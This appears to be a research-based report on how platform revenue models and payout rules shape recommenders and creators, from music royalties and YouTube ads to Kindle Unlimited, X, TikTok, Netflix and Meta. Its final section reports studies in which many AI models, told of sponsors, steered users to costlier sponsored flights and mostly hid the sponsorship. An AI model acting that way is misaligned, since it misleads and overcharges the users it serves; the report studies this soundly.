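iMusician, a company that distributes music to streaming services, says a play's weight can rise with the artist's professional status and with fans' active engagement. Suppose professional status doubles the weight, and in the original example P has it while Q doesn't. P's 90 plays count as 180, so P gets $18.95 of the $20 instead of $18, and Q gets $1.05 instead of $2. The small artist loses nearly half, but the professional gains only 5%. This may explain why Moreau and colleagues found so little benefit to professionals. If they already receive nearly all the plays, doubling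 the weight of those plays leaves very little money to take from anyone else.

The boost for active engagement is more directly relevant to recommendations, because a song that a fan seeks out can earn more than one that plays automatically. Deezer also counts no more than 1,000 streams from each user. If a play is worth one cent, an account that streams a song 9,000 times can earn it $10 instead of $90. Deezer extended the scheme to songwriters' royalties in France in January 2025, through an agreement with the collecting society Sacem.

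Complete Music Update (2025) reports that some musicians' representatives call Deezer's and Spotify's systems a "reverse Robin Hood" that moves money to superstars and big catalogue owners. It adds that Deezer's thresholds only reduce small artists' share, while Spotify's stop many of them from being paid for their tracks at all.

SoundCloud, a service popular with independent musicians, introduced user-centric payment in March 2021. SoundCloud (2021) said the rule would apply to advertising revenue as well as subscriptions. The change covered only about 100,000 independent artists, and SoundCloud kept paying most others pro rata, according to Music Business Worldwide's *SoundCloud is about to revolutionize streaming payouts*.

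A year later, SoundCloud said that independent artists were earning 60% more on average than they would under pro-rata (Music Week's *SoundCloud marks one year of user-centric royalties with Fan-Powered Friday*). But Music Business Worldwide's *User-centric* describes a study of 50,300 SoundCloud profiles, which found that income would at least double for 19% of artists and fall by 40% or more for 38.8%. These changes are much larger than the few euros the CNM found for most artists, though the CNM averaged over large groups and these figures are for individuals. Both SoundCloud comparisons apply the two rules to the same plays, so they don't show whether musicians changed what they made.

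### AI-generated music and the royalty pool

AI makes it much cheaper to produce tracks for bots to play. Deezer said in October that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). These tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent.

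In a $100 million pool divided pro rata, AI tracks with 1% to 3% of streams would earn $1 million to $3 million. If the service removed 85% of those streams as fraudulent, the rest would earn roughly $150,000 to $450,000. Deezer excludes the fraudulent streams it detects from royalty payments, so its human musicians probably lose much less to AI tracks than the number of uploads suggests. User-centric payment would also limit how much bots could take, but it would still pay for AI music that subscribers chose to play.

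Deezer has also changed its recommender. Between January 2025 and August 2026 it removed more than 42 million AI-generated tracks from its recommendations, partly to stop them from diluting the royalty pool. Concern about payouts thus directly changed which items the recommender could promote. In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would go further and delete AI-generated tracks linked to fraud (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*), as well as those that nobody had played for at least six months (PCWPlus, *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*).

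Many people have AI music in their collections without realising it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of the streaming users surveyed thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Yet of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% brought at least one such track. A single track was enough to be counted, and people who switch services may not be typical. All of Deezer's figures also depend on its own detection tool, which it licenses to other companies. Any AI track that the tool misses counts as human music, can still be recommended and draws royalties from the pool.

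## How do creators respond when a platform changes what it pays for?

The simulations of music payouts in the last section couldn't show whether a payment rule changes what people make. The best measurement comes from YouTube, where thousands of creators learned from a new editing tool that they could put more advertisements in their videos.

### YouTube's ten-minute threshold

YouTube used to allow one advertising break in a video shorter than ten minutes and any number in a longer one. Few creators knew this, because the option to add more breaks was a small box that appeared only for videos that were long enough. In November 2015 YouTube launched a tool that always showed the option and let creators drag breaks along a timeline.

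*Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2021) used this change to study how advertising affects the topics creators choose. The data cover 15,877 German channels and about 1.35 million videos uploaded between January 2013 and January 2017. Before the new tool, all these channels typically made videos shorter than ten minutes. The main estimates use the 10,599 channels that carried advertisements; together, these channels uploaded over a million of the videos.

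Kerkhof identified topics from the keywords that creators attach to their videos. The 1% of keywords with the most views in each month and category counted as mainstream, as did any video that used one of them. In science and technology in April 2015, that 1%, which included "diy" and "homemade", accounted for 45% of views.

Creators who began making longer videos changed their topics no more than creators who didn't. But this comparison could be misleading, because the creators who wanted more advertising breaks may also have been the most drawn to popular topics. Kerkhof therefore looked at the typical length of each channel's videos before November 2015. A creator who had been making eight-minute videos could reach the ten-minute threshold more easily than one who had been making three-minute videos, and neither had chosen that earlier length with the threshold in mind.

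For each extra minute in a channel's earlier typical length, two things changed after the tool arrived:

- The chance that the creator moved noticeably towards videos of 10 to 14 minutes rose by 2.9 percentage points.
- The chance that a video covered a mainstream topic fell by 0.6 points.

If the first change caused the second, the share of mainstream videos fell by about 20 percentage points (0.6 ÷ 2.9) among creators who moved past the threshold because it was within reach. Kerkhof (2024) gives a figure of 22.6 points in *Werbung und Themenvielfalt auf YouTube*, a German summary of the research. About 45% of videos were mainstream on average, so either figure means a drop of roughly half.

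The calculation assumes that a channel's earlier video length affected its later topics only through the threshold. Two checks support this assumption. Before November 2015, channels with longer videos showed no clear difference from channels with shorter videos in how their topics were changing. Channels without advertisements also did not start making more videos just over ten minutes long.

### Why more advertisements led to less popular topics

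Kerkhof's explanation is that advertising breaks deter viewers as a higher price would. If a make-up tutorial stops for a third advertisement, the viewer can easily find another tutorial. Someone watching a video about restoring a rare motorcycle has fewer alternatives, so the video's creator can add breaks without losing as many viewers.

Other results fit this explanation. Creators who gained the option to add breaks became about 20 points less likely to use the keywords most other creators were using. Comments on their videos also came from a smaller group of people, which suggests a more loyal audience. Only channels with at least 1,000 subscribers clearly changed their topics, probably because smaller ones had too little to gain. The creators who changed uploaded about two more videos a month, mostly on less popular topics, and made only slightly fewer mainstream ones.

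This is evidence against the common view that advertising always makes content more alike. In the model by Casner and Teh described earlier, advertising pushes creators towards broad content because it rewards larger audiences. An earlier study by Sun and Zhu found that bloggers on a Chinese platform also moved towards popular topics after it began sharing advertising revenue with them. Kerkhof points out that the advertisements on those blogs were unobtrusive. They gave readers no reason to leave, so bloggers could pursue the largest audience without worrying about competition.

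The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on how much the advertisements annoy people. But YouTube already had advertising before November 2015, and the new tool only made it easier to show more. Kerkhof's result therefore doesn't show whether a video site funded by advertising has more varied content than one funded by subscriptions. It also measures the effect of having the option to add breaks, which most creators used sparingly. In a sample of 500 channels, the average number of breaks in videos of ten minutes or more rose only from 0.86 to 1.04.

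The added variety did not clearly improve the videos. The share of ratings that were likes fell by about four percentage points from an average of 91%, though some viewers may have been complaining about the ad breaks. Views increased by an uncertain amount, possibly because YouTube takes a share of advertising revenue and recommended videos with more ad breaks more often. Kerkhof could not test this explanation. If it is right, the recommender helped spread the longer videos that the payment rule had encouraged creators to make.

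The studied channels also covered a wider range of topics, using 44% more distinct keywords in the 15 months after the change than in the 15 months before. But their videos remained just as concentrated on the most common keywords.

### Kindle Unlimited: from borrows to pages

Kindle Unlimited is Amazon's subscription library of ebooks, many of them self-published. Until July 2015, Amazon paid the author a flat fee each time a subscriber borrowed a book and read at least 10% of it. The Authors Guild's *Kindle Unlimited Royalty Pool Will Be Paid Per Page Starting July 1* puts the fee at $1.33 to $1.40 in the months before the change, whether the book was a short story or a 500-page novel. Some writers flooded the service with short works and excerpts, or published books one chapter at a time.

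On 1 July Amazon began paying by the page instead. It still set the size of a fund each month, but divided the fund among authors according to their share of all pages read. A page counted only the first time a customer read it, according to Amazon's announcement, which BroadwayWorld reproduced. Amazon said authors had asked for payments that better reflected how long books were and how much of them people read.

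The table compares the two rules, using a flat fee of $1.35 and July's rate of 0.58 cents a page. The books are invented.

| What one subscriber reads | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| A 20-page story, to the end | $1.35 | $0.12 |
| A 300-page novel, to the end | $1.35 | $1.73 |
| The same novel, up to page 40 | $1.35 | $0.23 |
| The same novel in ten parts, all to the end | $13.50 | $1.73 |

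The new rule removed the reward for splitting a novel and gave authors a reason to keep people reading. It also cut the income of poets and children's authors, whose books are short for good reasons. By contrast, music services that pay per play reward short songs.

The rate per page soon fell. In August, Amazon divided $11.8 million among 2.3 billion pages, or about 0.51 cents each, according to *Amazon KU Payment Drops 11 Percent For August* (Cader, 2015). By October the rate was 0.48 cents, according to *Kindle Unlimited Payment Drops Below Half A Cent Per Page* (Cader, 2015). These rates and the size of the fund imply that subscribers read about 30% more pages in October than in July, while the fund grew by less than 10%. The extra pages might have come from new subscribers, more absorbing books or padding, but the totals don't show which.

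Evidence about individual authors is anecdotal and doesn't show how the average author fared. The thriller writer J.A. Konrath earned $422 in June and $855 in July from subscribers reading one of his novels (Konrath (2015), in *konrath kindle unlimited numbers*). Konrath thought Amazon had deliberately overpaid for short works at first, because they are quick to write and it wanted to fill its catalogue. Overland's *Welcome to the jungle* (2015) contrasts Konrath, who did well, with newer novelists who lost income.

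Some authors responded by making books longer without giving people more to read. Schneier explains in *Amazon Unlimited Fraud* that Amazon knew only the furthest page a reader's device had reached, not which pages the person had read. An author could put a tempting link at the front of a 1,000-page file, send readers straight to the end, and collect payment for all 1,000 pages. Axios' *What we're reading* (2018) describes authors who padded books with large type, wide spacing and ghostwritten material, a practice called "book stuffing". A 3,000-page book could earn about $14 from one reader. GeekWire reports that in one case, the novel named on the cover made up less than 20% of the file and the author's other novels filled the rest.

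Because the fund was fixed each month, the money that went to authors who cheated came from other authors, and Amazon didn't directly pay more. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* says that Amazon still capped payment at 3,000 pages per book for each reader. In enforcing its rules, Amazon also blocked a book by the novelist Walter Jon Williams, who had put the table of contents near the end so that people browsing the free sample would see more of the story. Amazon eventually restored the book.

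Amazon still divides the fund by share of use, but now counts pages that subscribers listen to as well as pages they read. It now calls the service Kindle+ on its help page.

### X: from replies to original posts

X repeatedly changed how it pays creators between late 2024 and September 2026. It originally gave them a share of the revenue from ads in the replies to their posts, counting only ads shown to Premium subscribers. This gave creators a reason to start arguments, since more replies made room for more ads.

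On 8 November 2024, X began paying creators according to how much Premium subscribers engaged with their posts. Social Media Today reported that up to 25% of subscription payments would go to creators, and that engagement from people on more expensive plans would count for more. It roughly estimated that two million subscribers paying $8 a month would produce $4 million for creators, compared with the about $5 million X had been paying. Social Media Today thought the incentives would change little because creators would still want as many responses as possible. Creators also now had a reason to persuade their followers to subscribe.

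By April 2026, X paid creators according to how many times verified users saw their posts. Paying for views removes the direct reward for replies, but X's ranker determines which posts get views, and its August code weighted a reply ten times as heavily as a like. A creator paid only for views could therefore still earn more by provoking replies. Changing a payout rule may have little effect while the ranking score rewards the behaviour the old rule encouraged.

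X also cut payments to aggregators, accounts that mainly repost other people's material. Nikita Bier, then its head of product, wrote on 11 April that their payouts had been "reduced to 60% this cycle", a 40% cut, in a post that Impress Watch reproduced. He announced "another 20% deduction" for the next cycle, which would leave them with 40% of the original amount if X subtracted 20 percentage points, or 48% if it took a fifth of what remained. Accounts that habitually put "BREAKING" on their posts would face a permanent deduction.

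Social Media Today quotes Bier promising not to restrict anyone's reach, so X was changing what it paid for posts without announcing any change in how it ranked them. This could have tested whether payments alone alter what appears in a feed, but Bier announced the cut before anyone could measure its effect, and X soon replaced the whole scheme. X said in August that revenue sharing would end after 7 September (Moon, 2026, *X is replacing revenue sharing with a new original content rewards program*). The replacement pays for original posts and has stricter rules on AI (Pavithran, *New rules revealed*). *X creates a new revenue model for creators* (Mercante, 2026) describes it as an attempt to attract people who publish high-quality material.

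Instagram changed how it treated aggregators in 2024, removing reposts from its Explore page and giving original posts more prominence. Meta later said that time spent watching original Reels roughly doubled between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025. Some of that increase may have come from people watching more Reels of every kind.

### TikTok's one-minute threshold

TikTok used to pay creators from a fixed fund but later switched to rewarding videos longer than a minute. With a fixed fund, as at Kindle Unlimited, each view earns less as total viewing grows. A minimum length creates a different problem, because a 55-second video earns nothing but can qualify if it is lengthened to 61 seconds.

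Kerkhof found that after November 2015, German YouTube creators who had been close to the threshold made many more videos just over ten minutes long. TikTok creators have a similar reason to aim for just over a minute. But the YouTube creators seem to have moved to less popular topics because they were adding advertisements that might drive viewers away. TikTok's minimum length doesn't require creators to interrupt their videos, so it could lead to longer videos without making their topics more varied. A rise in videos just over a minute long would not prove that the payments caused it, since TikTok can also change how its recommender treats longer videos.

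### Why creators might stop trying

Platforms give creators an audience as well as money. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* cites a forecast that sponsorship will provide 59% of American social media creators' revenue in 2026, while payments from platforms will provide 24%. Creators need an audience to attract sponsors, so they benefit whenever the recommender shows their work. Many YouTube creators said they lost more than half their income in 2017, when YouTube began automatically removing advertisements from videos it considered unsuitable. Creators can also turn to their fans for income, and *YouTube “Adpocalypse”* (Andres, Rossi and Trembley, 2023) studies their move from advertising to payments from patrons.

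A recommender can reward good work too slowly to encourage it, as Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2026) prove for two standard learning algorithms in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*. In their model, a user arrives in each round and the platform recommends one creator based on how well each creator's earlier work suited users, before learning how good the new work is. Creators earn 1 for each recommendation, and their effort is subtracted from their earnings whether or not anyone sees the result.

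The argument has four steps:

1. Effort today can't win today's recommendation. It can only improve the creator's chances later.
2. The size of that improvement depends on the learning rate, which sets how strongly each new result changes the recommendations. Standard algorithms often lower this rate as they gather data, so one more video makes less and less difference.
3. Creators value later rewards less than immediate ones.
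4. Eventually, the small improvement in later chances is worth less than the cost of the effort.

Suppose the cost is the square of the effort, and a creator values each round 10% less than the one before. All future rounds together are then worth nine times as much as the present one. Effort adds at most the learning rate times the effort to the chance of a recommendation in each future round, so the benefit is at most 9 × learning rate × effort. Since the cost is effort², the creator gains only if:

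effort < 9 × learning rate

If the learning rate is 1 divided by the square root of the number of rounds, effort can't exceed 0.9 after 100 rounds, 0.09 after 10,000 or 0.009 after a million. Less patient creators put in even less effort.

Hu and colleagues propose algorithms that punish creators for poor work, an idea they take from content moderation. A creator who stops trying then loses far more than a few future recommendations. Under the first algorithm, effort no longer fades over time, though it is lower when more creators compete. If the cost is the square of the effort, quadrupling the number of creators roughly halves the effort each one makes. A second algorithm accounts for differences in users' tastes and encourages creators to specialise.

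Real recommenders probably don't weaken creators' effort as much as the proof suggests. In the model, creators plan all their work at the start and care only about recommendations. A real platform can reward good work within hours by showing a new video to a few people and promoting it if they like it. The model is most relevant where a recommender relies heavily on a creator's track record. Paying for each item's performance would reward effort without waiting for the recommender to learn, but the Kindle Unlimited case shows how easily authors can inflate a measure of performance.

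### Paying with exposure or cash

The model of exposure and cash in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* also shows which creators should get each. In the model, the quality of a creator's work is ability multiplied by effort. Viewers enjoy good work in their favourite category and get nothing from other categories, and they find time spent on any video or advertisement equally burdensome. A video outside a viewer's favourite category is therefore exactly as unpleasant as an advertisement.

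A platform can replace an advertisement with an unwanted video without driving the viewer away. It loses the advertising revenue, but the added exposure gives the creator a reason to work harder. Suppose an hour of advertising earns the platform 15 cents. A creator can make 30 cents from sponsors for each of the first thousand extra hours of exposure, 20 cents for each of the next thousand and 10 cents for each hour after that. The platform should provide two thousand hours, because each costs it less than the creator gains. After that, paying the creator cash is cheaper. If advertising rises to 25 cents an hour, the platform should stop after the first thousand hours.

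The platform pays cash only to the most able creators, because each unit of their effort produces more quality and is worth rewarding even after exposure has become an inefficient way to do it. Creators below a certain ability receive only exposure, and the least able receive nothing. A creator just above the minimum ability for exposure gets a substantial audience, while one just below it gets none. If real platforms behave this way, a small change in the recommender could remove a niche creator's whole audience.

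The way a platform earns money can also determine which creators get the chance to grow. Wang, Feng and Wan (2026), in *Dynamic Traffic Allocation for Revenue Maximization on Creator Economy Platforms*, model a platform that earns from both advertising and followers' payments. In the simpler version of their model, the value of showing a creator's work once is:

value = capability × (1 + value of a follower × new followers per showing)

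A creator's capability is how well they turn viewers into revenue. Suppose a star with a capability of 2 has already reached most potential fans, so each showing gains only 0.002 followers, while a newcomer with a capability of 1.5 gains 0.015. If followers add no value, the platform shows the star, who is worth 2 per showing against the newcomer's 1.5. If each follower is worth 100 times the creator's capability, the platform shows the newcomer, who is now worth 3.75 against the star's 2.4. Wang and colleagues find that the best policy still excludes creators below a minimum capability, and stops favouring successful newcomers once they have enough followers. Creators in their model don't decide how hard to work, so it explains who gets an audience but not how the prospect of an audience affects what people make.

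### What happens when users see fewer stars

A field experiment shows that recommendations can affect content production even when a platform pays its creators nothing. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues worked with a very large video platform, funded mainly by advertising, whose users both watch and upload short videos. For eight days in January 2021, the platform stopped recommending a random 15% of its most popular creators to a tenth of its users, while another tenth continued to see them.

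People who saw fewer very popular creators in their feeds spent 1.34% less time watching videos but uploaded 2.71% more of their own. The experiment changed what these people saw, not how many others saw their work, so a larger audience doesn't explain the extra uploads. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a feed full of very popular creators makes the competition look discouraging.

The extra uploads attracted about as much engagement per video as the comparison group's, so quality did not obviously fall. But eight days is too short to tell whether people would keep making more videos. To find out how creators respond to their own exposure, a platform would have to vary how often it recommends their videos, not just what it recommends to them. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* cites some evidence on this from Reddit, where Srinivasan found that anonymous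 contributors responded strongly to attention even though they had little chance of earning money or building a reputation.

An advertising platform that judged the January experiment only by watch time would have rejected the change. Zeng and colleagues estimated from the results that, if the platform valued uploads as well as viewing, recommending less popular creators would be better for several groups of users. How much viewing the platform should give up depends on how much a new video is worth to it, which an eight-day test can't measure.

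## Does the recommender change when a service changes how it earns?

Studying a service that adds or drops a source of income is a better test than comparing two services, because its catalogue, customers and engineers stay largely the same. Netflix and Facebook, for example, earn money in different ways, but they also carry different material, and people open them for different reasons. Any of these could explain a difference between their recommenders.

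Researchers can test whether a new source of income changes a recommender by comparing its rankings before and after the change, or by comparing customers who bring in different kinds of income. The two methods may give conflicting results. If a company trains one ranker on everyone's behaviour, adding advertising could change the recommendations for all customers, including those who pay to avoid advertisements. Comparing those customers with the ones who see advertisements would then show no difference, even though advertising had changed the recommendations for both groups.

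### Netflix adds advertising

In October 2022, Netflix announced an ad-supported plan for $6.99 a month in the US. Its ad-free plans then cost $10 to $20, and the new plan was $3 cheaper than HBO Max's ad-supported plan (Fortune, 2022). In July 2023, Netflix stopped selling its cheapest ad-free plan to new customers in the US and Britain (Fortune, 2023).

Netflix had tuned its recommender mainly for retention. Advertising gives it a reason to value hours of viewing as well, and some hours are worth more than others because they carry more ads. According to Advanced Television's *Movies carry fewer ads than series on streamers* (2026), the research firm Ampere found that American streaming services show just over five minutes of ads an hour on series and three on films. Ad breaks come about every 14 minutes in a series and every 36 minutes in a film.

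At an invented price of $25 per thousand showings of a 30-second advertisement, an hour of a series with five minutes of advertisements earns 25 cents, and an hour of film with three minutes earns 15 cents. If a renewal is worth $60, as in the earlier example, an hour of film makes up the 10-cent difference if it raises the chance of renewal by 0.17 percentage points more than an hour of a series does. Netflix therefore has a fairly weak reason to show more series to customers who see advertisements.

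Ampere counted advertisements, not recommendations, and its averages cover several services. To find out whether Netflix acts on this incentive, researchers would need to know how often it offers series and films on each plan's home screen. They couldn't simply compare customers on each plan, because the two groups differ. Hub Research (2025) found that 39% of Netflix's ad-free subscribers earned over $100,000, compared with 28% of those on the plan with advertisements. The catalogues differ too, because some licences don't allow Netflix to show a title with advertisements.

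A subscriber who had switched to a cheaper Netflix plan complained in CinemaBlend's *Hey, Netflix, Stop Suggesting Movies To Me I Can't Watch* that Netflix kept recommending titles that weren't available on that plan. This could mean that Netflix hadn't adapted its recommender to the plan or that it hoped to sell an upgrade, but one person's experience isn't enough to tell which.

The timing of the 2023 change offers a better comparison. Netflix withdrew its cheapest ad-free plan in Canada about a month before it did in the US, so for a few weeks new Canadian customers had a stronger reason to accept advertisements than new American ones. If Netflix ranks differently for customers who see advertisements, the average home screen of new Canadian customers should have shifted relative to that of new American customers during those weeks. Researchers would need Netflix's records to check this.

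### Meta sells an ad-free feed in Europe

In November 2023 Meta began offering ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram in the European Union, for €9.99 a month on the web and more on phones. People who didn't pay had to let Meta use their data for personalised advertising. Earlier that year, the EU's highest court had said that people who refuse such tracking should get an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

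BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, reports that it and 19 of its members complained to consumer authorities about the offer in the month it launched, and that several members complained to data protection authorities the following February. In July 2024 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta was breaking the Digital Markets Act, because users could not freely consent and had no equivalent service with less personalisation. Meta replied that it was following the court's direction, as Fortune (2024) reported.

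That November, Meta cut the web price to €5.99 and added a free option with less personalised ads (Fortune, 2024). BEUC (2026) objects that this option appeared on a later screen, with wording that discouraged people from choosing it. The Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 and said in July that the company still had to do more, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Agrees to Give EU Users More Personalized Ad Choice*.

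Meta then agreed to offer users a clearer choice from January 2026. They could share all their data and see fully personalised advertisements, or share less and see advertisements with more limited personalisation (European Commission, *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads*, 2025). A Commission spokesperson said at the time, "The case is not concluded" (The Brussels Times, *Meta moves to accommodate Europe on the issue of personalised ads*).

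These demands concern data and advertisements, not the order of posts in the feed. Meta has a financial reason to rank posts differently for subscribers, because an extra half-hour from a subscriber brings in no advertising revenue directly. But subscribers also write posts and comments that keep other people on the site, so their time still has some advertising value. Meta would also be unlikely to pay to train a separate ranker if few people subscribed. Since the Commission wants the less personalised service to be equivalent, Meta takes a legal risk if it gives those users a noticeably different feed.

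The new choice creates three groups of users who earn Meta different amounts per hour. Users who see fully personalised advertising probably earn it the most, those who see less personalised advertising earn it less, and subscribers earn it nothing beyond their fee. If Meta ranks posts by what each user earns it, the posts that hold attention longest should be most common in the first group's feeds and least common in subscribers' feeds. That pattern would be better evidence of such ranking than a single difference between subscribers and everyone else, but subscribers' feeds might also differ because people who pay to avoid advertisements have different tastes.

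### X sells a higher place

Twitter, now X, began selling verification for $8 a month in November 2022 and promised subscribers more prominence. The ranking code it published in March 2023 multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by four when showing them to followers and by two when showing them to other users. In a follower's feed, a subscriber's post with a score of 0.03 would rise to 0.12 and rank above a nonsubscriber's post with a score of 0.10.

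X's subscription fee works more like advertising than Netflix's does, because authors pay it partly to reach other people, though readers see an ordinary post. The code shows that X added a multiplier that raises the ranking scores of subscribers' posts, which is unusually clear evidence that payment affects what the service promotes. With the code and a set of candidate posts, a researcher could remove the multiplier, rank the posts again and see which ones the subscribers' posts had displaced.

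That calculation wouldn't show whether subscription income also changed the other weights. A researcher also couldn't attribute a rise in subscribers' posts to the boost alone, because X's creator payments gave subscribers another reason to post. X has replaced its ranking code since 2023, so those multipliers may not apply today.

X also sells a more expensive plan that removes advertisements for the reader. An author's boost and a reader's ad-free plan should have separate effects, so a study would have to record both the author's plan and the reader's.

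### TikTok adds a shop

TikTok opened a shop in the US in September 2023, adding commissions on sales to its advertising income. Even a small chance of a sale can greatly increase what TikTok earns from showing a video. EMARKETER forecasts that TikTok will earn $0.16 from advertising per hour of viewing, or about 0.13 cents per 30 seconds. If one in a thousand viewers of a 30-second video buys a $20 product through it and TikTok takes 6%, each showing earns another 0.12 cents on average, nearly doubling the income from that video.

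But a rise in shopping videos after the launch wouldn't prove that TikTok changed its ranking. Sellers make more of these videos once they can sell through them, so TikTok has more of them to recommend. A study would need to check whether TikTok shows shopping videos more often than other videos that similar users watch for as long and enjoy as much.

Indonesia provides a natural experiment. In late September 2023 its trade ministry banned sales on social media, and TikTok closed its Indonesian shop on 4 October. The shop reopened in December through a partnership with Tokopedia, an Indonesian online marketplace. TikTok therefore lost its commissions in Indonesia for about ten weeks while keeping them in neighbouring Malaysia. Product videos uploaded before the ban are useful for this comparison because their content didn't change when the shop closed. If TikTok had been promoting them for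 their commissions, they should have lost more views in Indonesia than similar videos did in Malaysia. Some loss would happen even without such promotion, since viewers are less interested in a product they can no longer buy.

### Free and paid listening and viewing

Spotify and YouTube earn more advertising revenue when a free user spends an extra hour on the service, but they earn nothing extra when a subscriber does. YouTube divides subscribers' fees among creators according to what subscribers watch, so a subscriber's extra hour affects how the money is divided more than how much YouTube pays out.

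Free and paid users may get different recommendations even from the same ranker, because the plans change how people behave. For years, Spotify limited how often free listeners on phones could skip songs, which gave its recommender less information about what they disliked. YouTube's paying subscribers can keep a video playing with the screen off, so they may choose more music and long interviews.

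An audit could avoid this problem by using pairs of automated accounts, one on each plan, that play the same items in the same order. If their recommendations differed by more than those of two accounts on the same plan, the plan would be the likely cause. If they didn't, advertising might still have influenced the ranker that both plans use.

### What AI assistants say about advertisements

AI assistants now recommend products too, and several companies have added advertising or shopping to assistants that they also sell by subscription. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared the companies' official statements as of May 2026:

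| Assistant | Advertising or shopping | What the company says |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Advertisements below answers on the Free and Go plans | Advertisements do not influence answers |
| AI Overviews (Google) | Advertisements above, below and, in some countries, within the overview | The usual auction systems choose them |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Advertisements below answers | An "ad voice" explains their connection to the conversation |
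| Meta AI | Shopping mode | Conversations may help personalise advertisements on Meta's other services |
| Perplexity | Purchases inside the assistant | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude (Anthropic) | No advertisements | Advertisers do not influence answers, and there are no unsolicited product placements |

In October, Google extended advertisements in AI Mode, its conversational search, to ten more countries and introduced them for follow-up questions in the US. It promised to label them clearly (Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). Google DeepMind is also hiring an engineering director to develop advertisements for the Gemini app that would draw on several messages in a conversation (Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*).

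OpenAI began testing advertisements in the US on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that the advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter its answers. By default, ChatGPT has no access to the advertisement below its answer. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations to find possible matches, and a separate language model proposes candidates.

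The advertising system therefore receives information about the conversation, but the model that answers receives none about advertisers. This prevents an advertiser from buying a mention in an answer, but advertising could still affect answers through the slower routes described in the first section. Each answer can have an advertisement below it, so a version of ChatGPT that takes three exchanges to solve a problem creates three places for advertisements, while one that solves it in a single exchange creates one. If OpenAI considered advertising revenue when choosing between these versions, it could choose the slower one without giving the model any information about advertisers. OpenAI says it does not "optimize for time spent" and puts users' trust ahead of revenue, but outsiders would find this much harder to check than where an advertisement appears.

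Advertising is still a small business for OpenAI. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put its advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion in August, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is less than a dollar a year per user, while a subscriber to the $20-a-month Plus plan pays $240 a year. The number of advertisers is growing quickly, and over 100,000 had used the service by October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. But OpenAI has signed deals with two advertising technology companies to fill unused space (The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*). Longer conversations earn OpenAI little extra as long as some space goes unsold, but that will change if advertisers compete for all of it.

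Commissions create a different incentive. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, letting people buy products inside ChatGPT, it said merchants would pay a fee on each completed purchase and that products sold this way would get no preference in the results. However, if several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT could rank them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout. OpenAI gave convenience as the reason, and buyers may well prefer a quicker purchase, but the rule also favours merchants who pay OpenAI a fee.

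Advertising could also affect which models people get to use. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) describes how, if better answers make each advertisement more valuable, a company would have less reason to reserve its best models for subscribers, and free and paid plans could become more alike. The plans now on sale don't show that this is happening. The paper suggests testing the idea by measuring whether better service raises advertising revenue per interaction when the number of advertisements and the user's purpose stay the same.

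### What models do when asked to favour sponsors

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what could happen if a company told its model about sponsors. They gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant, with instructions that named some sponsoring airlines and suggested, but didn't require, giving them priority. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one that cost roughly half as much.

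Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Models recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). All four companies have since released newer models, so these rates don't describe their current assistants.

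Because the instructions suggested favouring sponsors, the experiment doesn't show that models favour them merely because they know who pays. A follow-up came closer to testing that. Wu and colleagues told the models the company's commission, which was 1%, 10% or 20%, and the customer's wealth. They then fitted each model's choices to an equation of this form:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = a − b × (extra cost ÷ customer's wealth) + g × commission in dollars

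The log-odds rise as the probability rises. Here a is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, b measures how much the burden on the customer affects its recommendations, and g measures how much the company's income affects them. On a $1,300 flight, raising the commission from 1% to 20% increases the company's income from $13 to $260. Yet most models responded more consistently to the customer's wealth than to the commission. Their recommendations seem to have depended more on the suggestion to favour sponsors than on a calculation of what the company would earn. Another possible reason is that some models already recommended the sponsor nearly every time, so a higher commission could barely increase that rate.

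When told to serve only the customer, many models recommended the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. In another test, the customer asked to book a specific unsponsored flight. When models brought up the sponsored alternative anyway, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. The researchers detected no false statements about the flights from any model, so a check for factual errors would have missed the problem.

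*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests with ten open models and two from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. For the two OpenAI models, the same request reduced the rate from 53% to zero. A table puts both prices side by side, which makes the more expensive sponsored flight harder to justify. But few users will think to ask for one if they don't know the assistant has a sponsor.

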